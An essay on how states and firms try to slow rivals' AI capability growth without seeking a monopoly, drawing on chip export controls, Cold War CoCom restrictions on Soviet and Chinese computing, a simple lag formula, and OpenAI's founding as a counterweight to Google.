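# Restraining rivals' AI capability growth without seeking a monopoly

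## What it means to restrain a rival without seeking a monopoly

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier models, which are among the most capable artificial intelligence systems in existence at a given time. Training one takes vast amounts of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, and a good deal of research know-how. The leader is the developer or state that is ahead at a given moment, and a follower is one that is behind, though the order can change. Leaders and followers have both tried to influence how fast others advance, by refusing to sell chips, backing a competitor's competitor, or giving away software that someone else was charging for. Some of these moves had a more modest purpose than winning a race outright, although commentary on AI often interprets them as attempts to do so.

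Restraint means trying to slow or limit a rival's growth in capability without trying to become the only holder of that capability. An actor pursuing a monopoly strategy tries to be the only one with a decisive capability and to keep others from ever getting it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "monopoly strategy" in nearly this sense. Its main example is the call by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

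A leader that restrains a rival without seeking a monopoly expects the rival to reach the leader's current level of capability eventually. It cares about how many months that takes and what it does with them, whereas a would-be monopolist would see the rival reaching that level as a defeat.

The American nuclear monopoly shows how hard it is to keep a monopoly. It lasted four years, and Graylin cites this in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* against the belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain a permanent advantage. Secrecy failed because Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. The United States also proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled fissionable raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*,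 cites the explanation that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did not launch them, and its monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence.

In the Baruch episode, an offer to give up a monopoly could look like a plan to lock one in. A rival therefore has good reason to doubt a leader who says a chip ban is only meant to buy time, since the ban looks the same to the rival whatever its aim. Restraint alone may provoke the same response as a bid for monopoly, and an actor that wants only restraint has to count that among its drawbacks.

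### Why an actor might want restraint and nothing more

Much of the case for restraint is that it gives more time to make AI safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two AI powers and treats safety research as a stock of knowledge that lowers the chance of catastrophe at every later level of capability. A leader that slows down reaches each level knowing more about safety, but it also spends longer there and lets the follower close in. In Gan's simulations, two rules reduced the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raised the world's, because they slowed the leader late, when the follower could catch up at high capability. Slowing the follower doesn't have this drawback in the model. If the follower does less research of its own or gets less knowledge from the leader, the leader can stop for longer and still be ahead. Gan makes clear that the numbers in the model describe a scenario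 and are not estimates.

The philosopher Toby Ord drew a related worry from the history of the atomic bomb. According to Hatz, Ord argues that even with security like that at Los Alamos, where the bomb's designers worked, an AI project's key ideas would leak, rival teams would stay close behind, and very little time would remain for safety research at the end. Restraint is only a partial answer to this problem, because months gained over a rival improve safety only if the leader uses them for safety, and withholding chips from the rival doesn't make the leader do that.

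States also care about relative power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival with far stronger systems would threaten their survival. A state in front may therefore want to stay moderately ahead, and a state behind may want to stop the leader from pulling away. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that fear of a shifting balance can make governments quick to use force in a crisis, even when the fear is groundless. If they are right, a gap wide enough to frighten the follower causes the same alarm as a bid for monopoly, so an actor concerned with balance should want the gap to stay below some maximum as well as above some minimum.

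Firms and the governments that buy from them have a commercial version of the same concern. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how a leading developer can entrench itself even while its performance edge shrinks, because customers who build its models into their daily work find it hard to switch, and early profits pay for a scale that others cannot match. Anyone who wants the market to stay competitive has a reason to act before the leader is entrenched. The target in such cases is usually the leader, and the party restraining it is often a follower with no prospect of a monopoly for itself.

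### The indirect means

Denial restrains a rival by withholding an input it needs. The input has to be hard to replace, so chips are the usual candidate, and the leading case is the American rules that have limited chip sales to China since 2022. The debate over denial is mostly about how the target will respond. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues that cutting off chips speeds up the growth of China's own chip industry and makes China less reliant on American technology. He grants that in a direct conflict some controls might give allies time to coordinate and the military time to prepare, so on his view denial has some merit as restraint. But he thinks controls could never deliver permanent dominance, which rules denial out as a monopoly strategy.

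A second method is to help a counterweight, a weaker competitor whose growth limits a stronger one. The helper can provide money, chips or staff, or simply buy the competitor's products. In international relations, this logic is known as balancing. A state that faces a stronger one can build up its own strength or lend its strength to others whom the stronger one also threatens. The balancer wants to prevent anyone from dominating, and need not come out on top itself. Smaller states can also play stronger ones off against each other. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) suggests that advanced economies without frontier models of their own may try to do this with Washington and Beijing. Helping a counterweight is risky because the helper seldom controls the competitor it has strengthened, and that competitor may become the next leader if it succeeds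 in limiting the current one.

The other old idea comes from economics. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, asked how a dominant firm can harm competitors without predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until the small ones give up. Predatory pricing is unattractive because the large firm sells more and so loses money faster than its victims, and the later profits are speculative. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm competes with a fringe of small firms. When the fringe's production costs rise, it cuts output, and part of the demand it served shifts to the dominant firm. The strategy is profitable if the price the dominant firm can charge at its old level of output rises by more than its own average cost does. This condition is easier to meet when customers cut back less in response to higher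 prices.

Raising rivals' costs can work without driving anyone out of the market. The examples in the 1983 paper include suppliers who agree to boycott a shop, a mandatory product standard that costs its sponsor almost nothing, and research races in which less efficient firms must match the leader's effort. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) extended the analysis to firms that buy more of an input than they need. An AI developer could raise its rivals' costs by reserving chip supply years ahead or lobbying for a safety rule that it already met, without refusing to sell anyone anything. It might also have honest reasons for doing either, and an outsider would struggle to tell what its motive was. Denying rivals an input entirely is the limiting case, equivalent to an infinite price. Customers bear part of the cost, since higher costs generally mean higher prices.

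A leader can also restrain others by selling them chips or models on conditions. The buyer may come to depend on the leader and then have less reason to pay for an industry of its own. AI Frontiers describes a version of this in which great powers attach terms to export approvals to tie other countries to themselves and shut the adversary out of those markets. This is close to the opposite of denial. A leader cannot both sell and withhold the same chip, and every chip sold to gain future influence adds to the buyer's capability today. The influence also lasts only while the buyer has no adequate alternative supplier, and a threat to stop deliveries gives the buyer good reason to find one.

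A follower can reduce the leader's revenue by releasing an open-weight model, one whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and run. If the model is nearly as good as the leader's product, it limits what the leader can charge, and so what the leader can spend on its next model. According to AI Frontiers, China may be undercutting American market share this way. Graylin doubts that any such national plan exists. He says Alibaba released its models to bring customers to its cloud business, and DeepSeek did so to attract researchers. The pressure on prices would be the same in either case. Unlike other methods, open release cannot be reversed, as Pilz and colleagues point out, and it strengthens every other follower as well as the one that released the model.

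Threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres or training runs is direct coercion and a different approach from any of these. Hendrycks and colleagues base their own proposal on such threats, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats them as a separate strategic regime.

### What spreads easily and what does not

Each of these methods depends on diffusibility, meaning how easily a capability or an input spreads to those who did not create it. Diffusibility varies across the different parts of AI. A frontier model depends on chips, algorithms, weights and skilled people, and it produces outputs. Each of these requires different means to copy.

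Chips spread least because turning a stolen design into a chip takes fabrication plants and machinery that few firms have. Smuggling moves chips without adding to their number, and while one developer is using a chip, another cannot. Hatz notes that several writers compare chips with fissile material for this reason. The comparison is imperfect, because a follower can rent time on chips in another country over a network, which nobody could do with uranium.

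Denying chips to a trailing rival seems to do more to keep it from reaching the frontier than to keep it from matching older models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ran regressions on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to training compute. Technique matters much more for weaker models, and the compute major developers needed to reach one modest score fell fiftyfold over the period. The study relies mainly on a single benchmark, and its data stop in early 2025.

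Algorithms, the methods by which developers turn compute into capability, are ideas that others can reuse, though a follower needs skill and some experiments to get a borrowed one working. Developers used to learn most of each other's algorithms from publications. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023, a change that Pilz and colleagues take as typical of frontier developers. They concluded that methods now spread through leaks, parallel invention and, above all, staff who change employers. The results of Mertens and colleagues are consistent with methods spreading only partly. Progress shared by all developers made compute about 7.5 times more effective over the period they studied, yet among smaller models some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. Differences that large would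 be hard to explain if every good method spread immediately, though some of them may reflect better data or engineering that a paper could not pass on.

A model's weights are stored as a file, and anyone who obtains it, by theft or because the owner published it, has the model's full capability as soon as the transfer ends. Weights are therefore the layer where a lead can disappear overnight. But they do not contain the knowledge needed to train the next model, and running the current one for millions of users still requires chips.

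The leader's business is selling its model's outputs. A follower needs only an account and money to collect those outputs and train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. The leader can try to spot and block such customers, but it cannot stop selling outputs altogether without giving up its revenue.

A rival can hire experienced researchers but can't copy them, and some of what they know isn't written down. Restricting a rival's access to talent is awkward for a country whose laboratories depend on foreigners. According to Graylin, about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China.

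### How long a lead lasts

A short formula shows how two of these layers, chips and algorithms, combine. It measures capability by effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Let C_L be the leader's physical compute today and C_F the follower's. Let c and a be the yearly growth rates of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, each given as the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so a quantity that quadruples every year grows at ln 4, or about 1.39. The follower gets better algorithms d years after the leader.

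The follower today works with methods d years old, so its effective compute is below the leader's by a factor of C_L/C_F for the chips and by a further factor of e^(a·d) for the methods. Its own effective compute grows by a factor of e^(c + a) each year. The lag T is the time that this growth needs to cover the distance to the leader's present level, and taking logarithms gives

T = [ln(C_L/C_F) + a·d] / (c + a)

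The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rates.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the leader has ten times the follower's compute, that compute grows fourfold a year and that algorithms improve threefold a year. Then ln 10 is 2.30 and c + a is ln 4 + ln 3, or 2.48. If algorithms spread at once, the follower's lag is 2.30/2.48 of a year, or about 11 months. If they take six months to spread, the lag rises to about 14 months, and if they take two years, it rises to about 22 months.

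Algorithms in the example improve threefold in a year, so one year of successful secrecy adds about five months to the lead, the same as a threefold advantage in chips. Secrecy is therefore a serious alternative to denying rivals chips for as long as it holds. But a tenfold advantage gives the leader fewer months when the whole field moves faster, because growth is in the denominator.

When denial works, the assumption of equal growth is the first to fail, because denial is meant to slow the growth of the follower's compute. If that compute stopped growing while algorithms kept spreading immediately, the follower would still reach the leader's present level, but in about 25 months instead of 11.

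The algorithmic term *a* also depends on compute. Researchers find new methods by running experiments, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of compute spent on those experiments, with ideas growing harder to find over time. If that is roughly right, denying a follower chips also slows its own discovery of new methods. Even measuring *a* is difficult, because compute and algorithms have improved together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates them by estimating the return to compute only among models trained with the same recipe, then treating the remaining improvement as algorithmic.

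A borrowed method may also be worth less to a follower than to the leader. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares small language models of two designs, the transformer used in today's systems and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Most of the other improvements tested gave the same gain at every size. The largest models had under 30 million parameters, so applying the results to frontier models is a long extrapolation, but they suggest that a follower short of chips would lag by longer than the formula gives.

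A pause by the leader also affects how long its lead lasts. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it absorbs less as it nears a leader that has stopped. If u is the ratio of absorbed progress to own research when the leader halts, the leader stays ahead for (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u times its original lead. With u at 3.9, a six-month lead allows a halt of about twelve months. Similarly, in the worked example, if the follower has no methods except the leader's, a halt freezes those too. Only compute growth then closes the gap, and the 11 months become about 20.

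The formula's most serious omission, which works against the leader, is the capability that the follower takes from the leader's finished models. Stolen or published weights reduce the lag to the time it takes to copy a file, whatever the ratio of chips. Training on the leader's outputs has a milder effect, which can be treated as a saving in compute. If it saved the follower two thirds of the compute it would otherwise need (an assumed figure, like the rest), a lag of 11 months would shrink to about 6, and a leader that had spent a year keeping its algorithms secret would have lost the whole benefit by selling access to its models.

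## Cold War export controls on Soviet and Chinese computing

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep advanced computers out of the Soviet Union. The committee operated from Paris between 1950 and 1994. From the late 1970s, its members relaxed the rules for China, which by then was a counterweight to the Soviet Union and a promising market.

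American officials did not expect to keep the Soviet Union from ever having good computers, so their export controls were an attempt at restraint rather than monopoly. In 1976 a Defense Department task force proposed controls on a specific list of critical military technologies to preserve American lead time. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) describes the goal as keeping a relative advantage in key areas while accepting that the other side might eventually catch up.

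### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no founding treaty. Seven countries started it and membership eventually reached seventeen, including Japan and most of NATO, but no member was legally obliged to attend or to follow its decisions. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) described CoCom in detail in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of its 1979 report for the US Congress, *Technology and East-West Trade*. OTA doubted that the members had ever written their understanding down. West German officials told OTA that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because other members, notably the French, would not acknowledge it in public.

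The members agreed on three common lists, covering munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with possible military uses. Computers were on the industrial list. Members embargoed some of the items on this list, limited the quantity of others, and allowed sales of the rest as long as the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. The embargo list reached 285 items in January 1952, during the Korean War, and was down to 149 by 1976.

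A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government to request a one-time exception, which every member of the committee had to approve. In practice, the United States was almost the only member to refuse. The committee rejected 31 of 1,087 requests in 1977, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. Yet about half of all requests came from the United States itself, probably because its computers were the most advanced and so the most likely to need an exception. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up more than half of it in each of the last four years. The high approval rate is a poor measure of how strict the system was, because governments often settled awkward cases privately instead of submitting them to the committee.

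CoCom had no power to punish anyone, so each member policed its own firms under national law. At first, aid gave the United States strong leverage over the other members. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with the East came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Congress had threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but no administration ever carried out the threat. The United States kept one lasting source of leverage, its re-export law, under which a French firm, for example, needed an American licence to resell American equipment it already owned.

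Export controls could be futile when one country acted alone. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the policy nine months later, but the contract eventually went to a French firm.

### The decision to copy IBM

Soviet computing started only slightly behind American computing. The first Soviet stored-program computer ran in 1951, less than a year after its American counterpart according to OTA, and factories were producing it two years later. The gap then widened. American computer makers grew out of a business equipment industry that worked closely with its customers, and the Soviet Union had no such industry. The Soviet military could have spent enough on computing in the early 1960s to narrow the gap, but apparently chose not to.

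By then Soviet planners wanted computers for record-keeping and data processing, which called for a family of compatible machines, so that users who needed more power could move to a larger model without rewriting their programs. IBM's System/360, which reached customers in the mid-1960s, was the most successful such family. The Soviet government announced its own family in 1967. Five Eastern European countries joined the project in 1969, and the partners apparently made their final decision to follow IBM's design that year. The resulting ES EVM (Unified System) computers, which Western analysts usually called Ryad, went into production in 1972.

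The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) gives two main reasons for copying IBM's design. The design came with a large stock of existing software, which Soviet planners hoped to use on their new machines immediately. More important, in the CIA's view, copying a proven product removed much of the risk. Other Western manufacturers had already built successful machines on the same design.

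Export controls did little to prevent this. IBM itself supplied much of the software information, which people regarded as public. Soviet organisations legally owned some IBM systems and could take part in SHARE, a users' group that exchanged programs. According to the CIA, IBM's technical documents, both open and proprietary, helped the Ryad developers more than studying IBM hardware did.

But the software was hard to get working. Soviet specialists had at least a surface understanding of System/360 software within a year or two of its first delivery. The CIA reports that the Soviet Union and its partners then took about as long to duplicate the operating systems (the programs that manage a computer's resources) as IBM had taken to write them. They had to write their own microcode, the lowest layer of instructions, because IBM's was designed for circuits that ran at different speeds. Young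 programmers disliked the tedious work of translation, and skills such as testing and integrating a large system were hard to learn from documents.

The copies varied in quality. An East German model, the ES-1040, ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble, while Hungarian engineers failed to run a System/360 program on the Soviet-designed ES-1020. The adapted operating systems kept IBM's English commands, and some operators worked with a dictionary beside them. On the larger ES-1050, Soviet engineers mounted the chips on twelve-layer circuit boards, though American designers typically used no more than four layers for a similar number of components. The CIA suspected that the Soviet engineers had followed enthusiastic Western articles about boards with many layers, and hadn't noticed that American developers had since become less keen on them because more layers meant more defective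 boards.

OTA still considered Ryad a significant achievement. It greatly improved the Soviet bloc's ability to make computers, and its members were satisfied enough to base a second series on IBM's next family, the System/370, but they had to keep following IBM. The CIA found no significant Soviet improvements to the software they had copied. It also expected copying to become harder, because IBM was moving more of its operating system into proprietary microcode, which Soviet agencies would have to steal.

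### Estimates of the Soviet lag

OTA reprinted the economist Martin Cave's 1977 comparisons, which match American machines with similar Soviet ones and count the years between their introductions. The CIA made its own estimates in 1980.

| What the estimate compares | Lag in years | Source |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 650 and Ural 1 (1955) | 1 | Cave, in OTA |
| IBM 702 and Ural 4 (1962) | 7 | Cave, in OTA |
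| IBM 7094 and BESM-6 (1966) | 4 | Cave, in OTA |
| IBM System/360 and ES series (1972–73) | 6–8 | Cave, in OTA |
| General-purpose computers, mid-1970s | about 7 | CIA |
| Manufacturing methods for one common type of chip, about 1980 | 5–7 | CIA |

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on what is being compared. Cave's count by generation gives a lag of six years for the first Soviet computer because it starts from an American machine of 1946, whereas OTA's comparison of stored-program computers gives less than a year. Dates of introduction also leave out how many machines each side built and how well they worked. Eastern factories made Ryad computers more slowly than IBM had made the originals, and the machines did not fully match IBM's performance, so a lag of seven years probably understates the difference users experienced.

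The estimates at least agree that the Soviet Union was not catching up. The CIA expected it to fall further behind, and predicted that in the late 1980s it would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a gap of about fifteen years.

### Controls or Soviet planning

*Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) dates CoCom's controls on computers to 1958, so the controls coincided with much of the growth in the Soviet lag. They are unlikely to explain all of it. The Soviet Union made little effort to get Western computer technology in the 1950s, so there was little to deny it.

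Western firms sold whole factories to other Soviet industries, which makes those industries a useful comparison for computing. OTA reports that the Soviet Union ordered more than $3.5 billion worth of chemical plants from the West between 1971 and 1975. These and earlier purchases raised output substantially, and Western-supplied plants made 60 percent of Soviet polyethylene in 1975. Yet the industry still lagged in new products and had only limited success in copying the equipment. Fiat helped build a huge car factory at Togliatti, and the Soviet government renewed Fiat's contract twice, apparently because Soviet engineers had not significantly improved on the technology. Some of the chemical plants were too new to judge conclusively in 1979, but the comparison suggests that freer computer sales would have given Soviet users better machines without making Soviet industry much better at designing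 them.

Several historians conclude that the controls had little effect. Levin and colleagues point out that the gap did not close after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969, and blame Soviet planning and weak links between research and industry. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (Kline and Hwang, 2021) summarises two studies with similar findings. Thane Gustafson argued in 1981 that technology transfer depends less on what the supplier gives away than on whether the receiver can use it creatively. Alan Dobson wrote in 2010 that Washington had realised by the 1960s that the embargo did little to limit Soviet war-making capacity. He judged it mostly symbolic after that, except in the early Reagan years.

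The argument from the 1970s is weaker than it looks because export controls were only partly relaxed, so the decade did not show what the Soviet Union would have done with free access. OTA found that the systems still under embargo were often the ones Soviet buyers wanted most. Western countries sold the Soviet Union only about $150 million worth of computers between 1972 and 1977, and OTA expected sales to rise sharply if the rules eased.

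Other evidence suggests that the controls had an effect, mainly on the military side. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites Philip Hanson's 1981 study, which judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. It also cites Maurice Mountain, who estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain had directed the Defense Department's export control effort, so he was assessing his own work. A few years later the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. If the equipment that got through sped up Soviet weapons programmes, the equipment the controls stopped would presumably have sped them up further.

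Lind and Mastanduno think that export controls plausibly helped maintain the Western lead, but that Soviet economic inefficiency was perhaps its most important cause. This seems the best reading of the evidence. The controls mattered most for equipment that the Soviet Union could use as soon as it arrived, and less for its ability to produce new designs.

### Leakage through allies

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved equipment of this kind. In 1987 American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had propellers more sophisticated than any the Soviet Union had made before. The propellers were quiet, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track. An investigation found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken the rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery. According to the articles that Kline and Hwang summarise, the sales also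 included computer equipment. The sales caused a backlash in the United States, and Japan and Norway revised their export controls.

OTA had reported in 1979 that Soviet industry lagged in machine tools, particularly advanced models such as those under numerical control, and had great difficulty copying Western technology for cutting and grinding gears. Buying the milling equipment let the Soviet Union get around this weakness, because operating machines is much easier than learning to design and build them. A few machines from two allied firms were enough to help make submarines quieter, whereas the bloc had to spend years adapting System/360 software before it could benefit from it.

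Western technology also reached the Soviet Union by other routes. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* mentions a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland that American rules would have blocked and that had probably already helped Soviet manufacturers. Soviet intelligence agencies also employed several thousand officers to collect Western technology, according to a study that Levin and colleagues cite. Theft on that scale suggests that the Soviet Union valued the restricted technology and that the controls could not keep all of it out of Soviet hands.

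The effort to stop leaks strained the alliance. Frustrated by lax enforcement, the United States applied its own rules to allied firms abroad, which Lind and Mastanduno say caused political crises. Some French officials believed that the United States used re-export licences to hold up French sales for commercial reasons. American executives believed that French, German and Japanese firms often evaded the rules with their governments' knowledge. OTA noted that the evidence for the American complaints was mostly anecdotal.

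### From the China differential to the China tilt

During the Korean War, CoCom's members placed stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Officials called the difference the "China differential", and the members abolished it in 1957. Gong, who used archives in four countries, describes a second differential that took effect in 1969 and was meant to hinder Chinese nuclear weapons tests. It halted licensing of 42 items for Chinese buyers but simplified licensing for Soviet buyers. At a meeting in November 1968, the American delegation had argued that computers could make nuclear warheads more efficient and missiles more accurate, and that "no computers as defined by the Coordinating Committee should be exported" to China.

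America's allies wanted to sell computers. Japan's foreign ministry told Washington in October 1968 that it would not accept tighter controls on computer exports to China. The British government was paying about half of private firms' research costs in an advanced computing programme and wanted new markets for the results. In 1972 a Japanese computer firm proposed that the prime minister take computers to Beijing as gifts, but CoCom's rules prevented it.

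President Nixon ended the general American embargo on China in 1971 to help improve relations. In March 1972 the State Department found a commercial reason to go further, observing that the differential hurt American firms more than their competitors because the more sophisticated American computers fell under the embargo while some less advanced foreign models did not. By March 1975 the members had removed 41 of the 42 items from the differential, leaving only computers.

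The 1973 oil crisis then made China a more attractive customer. It had oil to sell and needed powerful computers to analyse seismic data from possible new fields. In 1974 the French subsidiary of the American firm Control Data agreed to supply a Cyber 172 and its software, in a $6.7 million joint deal with a French oil firm. Control Data's Canadian subsidiary had been competing for the same business.

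American policy at this stage was to treat China and the Soviet Union alike. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told Deng Xiaoping in 1975 that neither country could have computers capable of ten million operations per second. That September the American government refused to license the export of a Burroughs B-7700 computer to China. The machine had many possible uses and would have required strict inspections that China would not accept. Control Data's Cyber 172 was about as sophisticated, but its purpose was limited to seismic work. Washington approved it in October 1976, after Control Data had negotiated for a technician to spend eighteen months at the site, though without unrestricted access to the machine. American officials presented the approval as support for China's new leaders after Mao's death. Delivery took another three years.

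The strategic case for favouring China prevailed in 1979, when relations with Moscow deteriorated. Vice President Mondale told Chinese leaders in August that the United States would ease controls on several advanced technologies. In October the Defense Department changed its guidelines so that reviewers would consider how each export affected the military balance. In effect, it could now approve a sophisticated computer for China and refuse the same one to the Soviet Union. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December persuaded the allies, and by the spring of 1980 CoCom's members had broadly accepted what Gong calls the "China tilt".

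A computing institute in East China soon received two IBM 3032 machines worth $15 million. Computers accounted for 22 percent of the American export licences for China processed in 1979 and 41 percent in 1981. In May 1982 Washington and Tokyo agreed to approve the IBM 3033 and a comparable Hitachi model. Gong judged both advanced enough to help with nuclear development, a danger the American delegation had cited in 1968 as a reason to sell China no controlled computers.

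Despite the tilt, officials still reviewed sales to China case by case, tried to keep the technology's sophistication low, and required safeguards against military use. Carter told Deng that a computer for purely civilian purposes would cause no problem. The United States also told Japan that China must not pass the sensitive technologies it received to a third country. The United States opened access further in 1983, which Levin and colleagues contrast with its strict controls on the Soviet Union at the time.

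After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States imposed an arms embargo covering everything on its munitions list and suspended some other licences, including those for satellites and crime-control equipment. These restrictions reversed only part of the earlier opening, and civilian technology continued to reach China. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has no named target countries, and each member decides for itself what to sell.

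### Whether the help built up a later rival

Jonathan Bingham and Victor Johnson wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1979 that it would be dangerous to use export controls to build up China at the Soviet Union's expense. West German officials told OTA that looser controls on China than on the Soviet Union might cause CoCom to disintegrate, which did not happen. China later became the main technological rival of the United States, so the warning about building it up has more force now than it had in 1979.

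The tilt helped Chinese computing. In 1975 the CIA judged that China's computers were only as effective as American ones from ten years earlier, and that the industry relied heavily on foreign technology. Imported machines gave research centres and oil geologists computing power that was unavailable at home. American firms also offered to modernise Chinese factories and send experts to train their staff, as General Electric did in Shanghai in 1979. Training and factory experience could remain useful long after the machines were obsolete.

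But much of this technology would have reached China anyway. In 1973, six years before the tilt, its government launched a $4.3 billion plan to import industrial plants, mainly from Japan and West Germany. It rejected a cheaper American offer for steel-rolling mills because the two countries had no diplomatic relations. In 1978 it spent $7.8 billion on foreign technology under a new plan. China chose to import on this scale, and other suppliers were competing to meet the demand. The United States could have withheld some of the best computers, but it probably could not have stopped the wider inflow of machinery and know-how.

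The Soviet experience is another reason to doubt that the transfers were decisive in China's later success. The Soviet Union also bought Western factories and had IBM's designs and software, yet it did not become a leader in computing. For some time after the tilt, China seemed to have similar weaknesses. Levin and colleagues report that in 1996 only 27 percent of China's research and development took place in the private sector, compared with about 80 percent in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But China became much better at absorbing foreign technology and building on it, which Lind and Mastanduno regard as an important difference from the Soviet case.

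Foreign technology contributed to that later growth, but most of it arrived after the Soviet Union collapsed. Between 2000 and 2012, most American high-technology exports to China either needed no licence or received one. A patent analysis cited by Levin and colleagues found that China's dependence on American technology rose until 2009 and then fell as its own research capacity grew. This trade had commercial motives and could no longer have been meant to counterbalance the Soviet Union.

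A weaker version of the claim, that the tilt helped China grow as part of a broader opening, is harder to dismiss. That opening included a scientific cooperation agreement and, from 1980, normal tariff treatment for Chinese goods. These probably did more for China's growth than the computers did, and the United States might have offered them later or on harder terms without the shared hostility to the Soviet Union. Gong's history stops in the early 1980s and does not estimate how much they mattered, so their effect remains uncertain.

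The strategic reason for helping China also did not last long, since the Soviet Union dissolved twelve years after Mondale's visit. China kept the skills and industrial capacity it had gained, which the 1989 embargo on new weapons deliveries could not take back.

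## OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

Several people and firms in AI have backed a weaker competitor against a stronger one, as Washington did when it eased computer sales to China partly to limit the Soviet Union. The best documented case is OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded in December 2015, when Google looked likely to reach advanced AI alone. Google ran a large research group, Google Brain, and had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before. Many of the founders' messages became public through a lawsuit, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and others that OpenAI released. The parties chose much of this material to help their own side in court, so the record is partial, but most of the messages date from years before the suit.

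### What the founders wanted

Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first if it was going to happen anyway. He suggested a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, because a future with widely distributed power seemed safest to him.

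A company that plans to be first and then share the result is not seeking a monopoly, but until it starts sharing, its rivals see only another competitor trying to win.

Musk feared DeepMind in particular. In February 2016 he told his co-founder Greg Brockman that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was one mind ruling the world. Ten years later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, he testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent and that "there was no counterbalance." Brockman argued more generally, in March 2016, that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

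The founders first competed with Google for researchers. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless compared to what Google and Facebook were spending. Donors gave far less than $1 billion. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI says it raised under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from others, while OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution at $38 million. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his staff, and OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 the next day. It later hired Ian Goodfellow, one of Google Brain's best-known scientists, but he had returned to Google by January 2018.

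OpenAI also published most of its early research, which helped it recruit. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as advanced AI drew nearer. Publishing helped Google too, and a leader with more chips can gain more from a follower's published discoveries than the follower does. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to train simulated figures to run and jump. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI at Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that a laboratory unable to match Google's scale might make things worse by publishing, because Google could copy each advance and apply it with far more compute.

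### The founders' fear of each other

By 2017 the founders had concluded that compute would decide the race. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000. He also recommended securing an "overwhelming hardware advantage", and thought that exclusive access to a new chip from the start-up Cerebras would put OpenAI far ahead. Although OpenAI had been set up to stop one company from dominating, the founders considered how to keep this important input for OpenAI alone, and discussed a merger with Cerebras.

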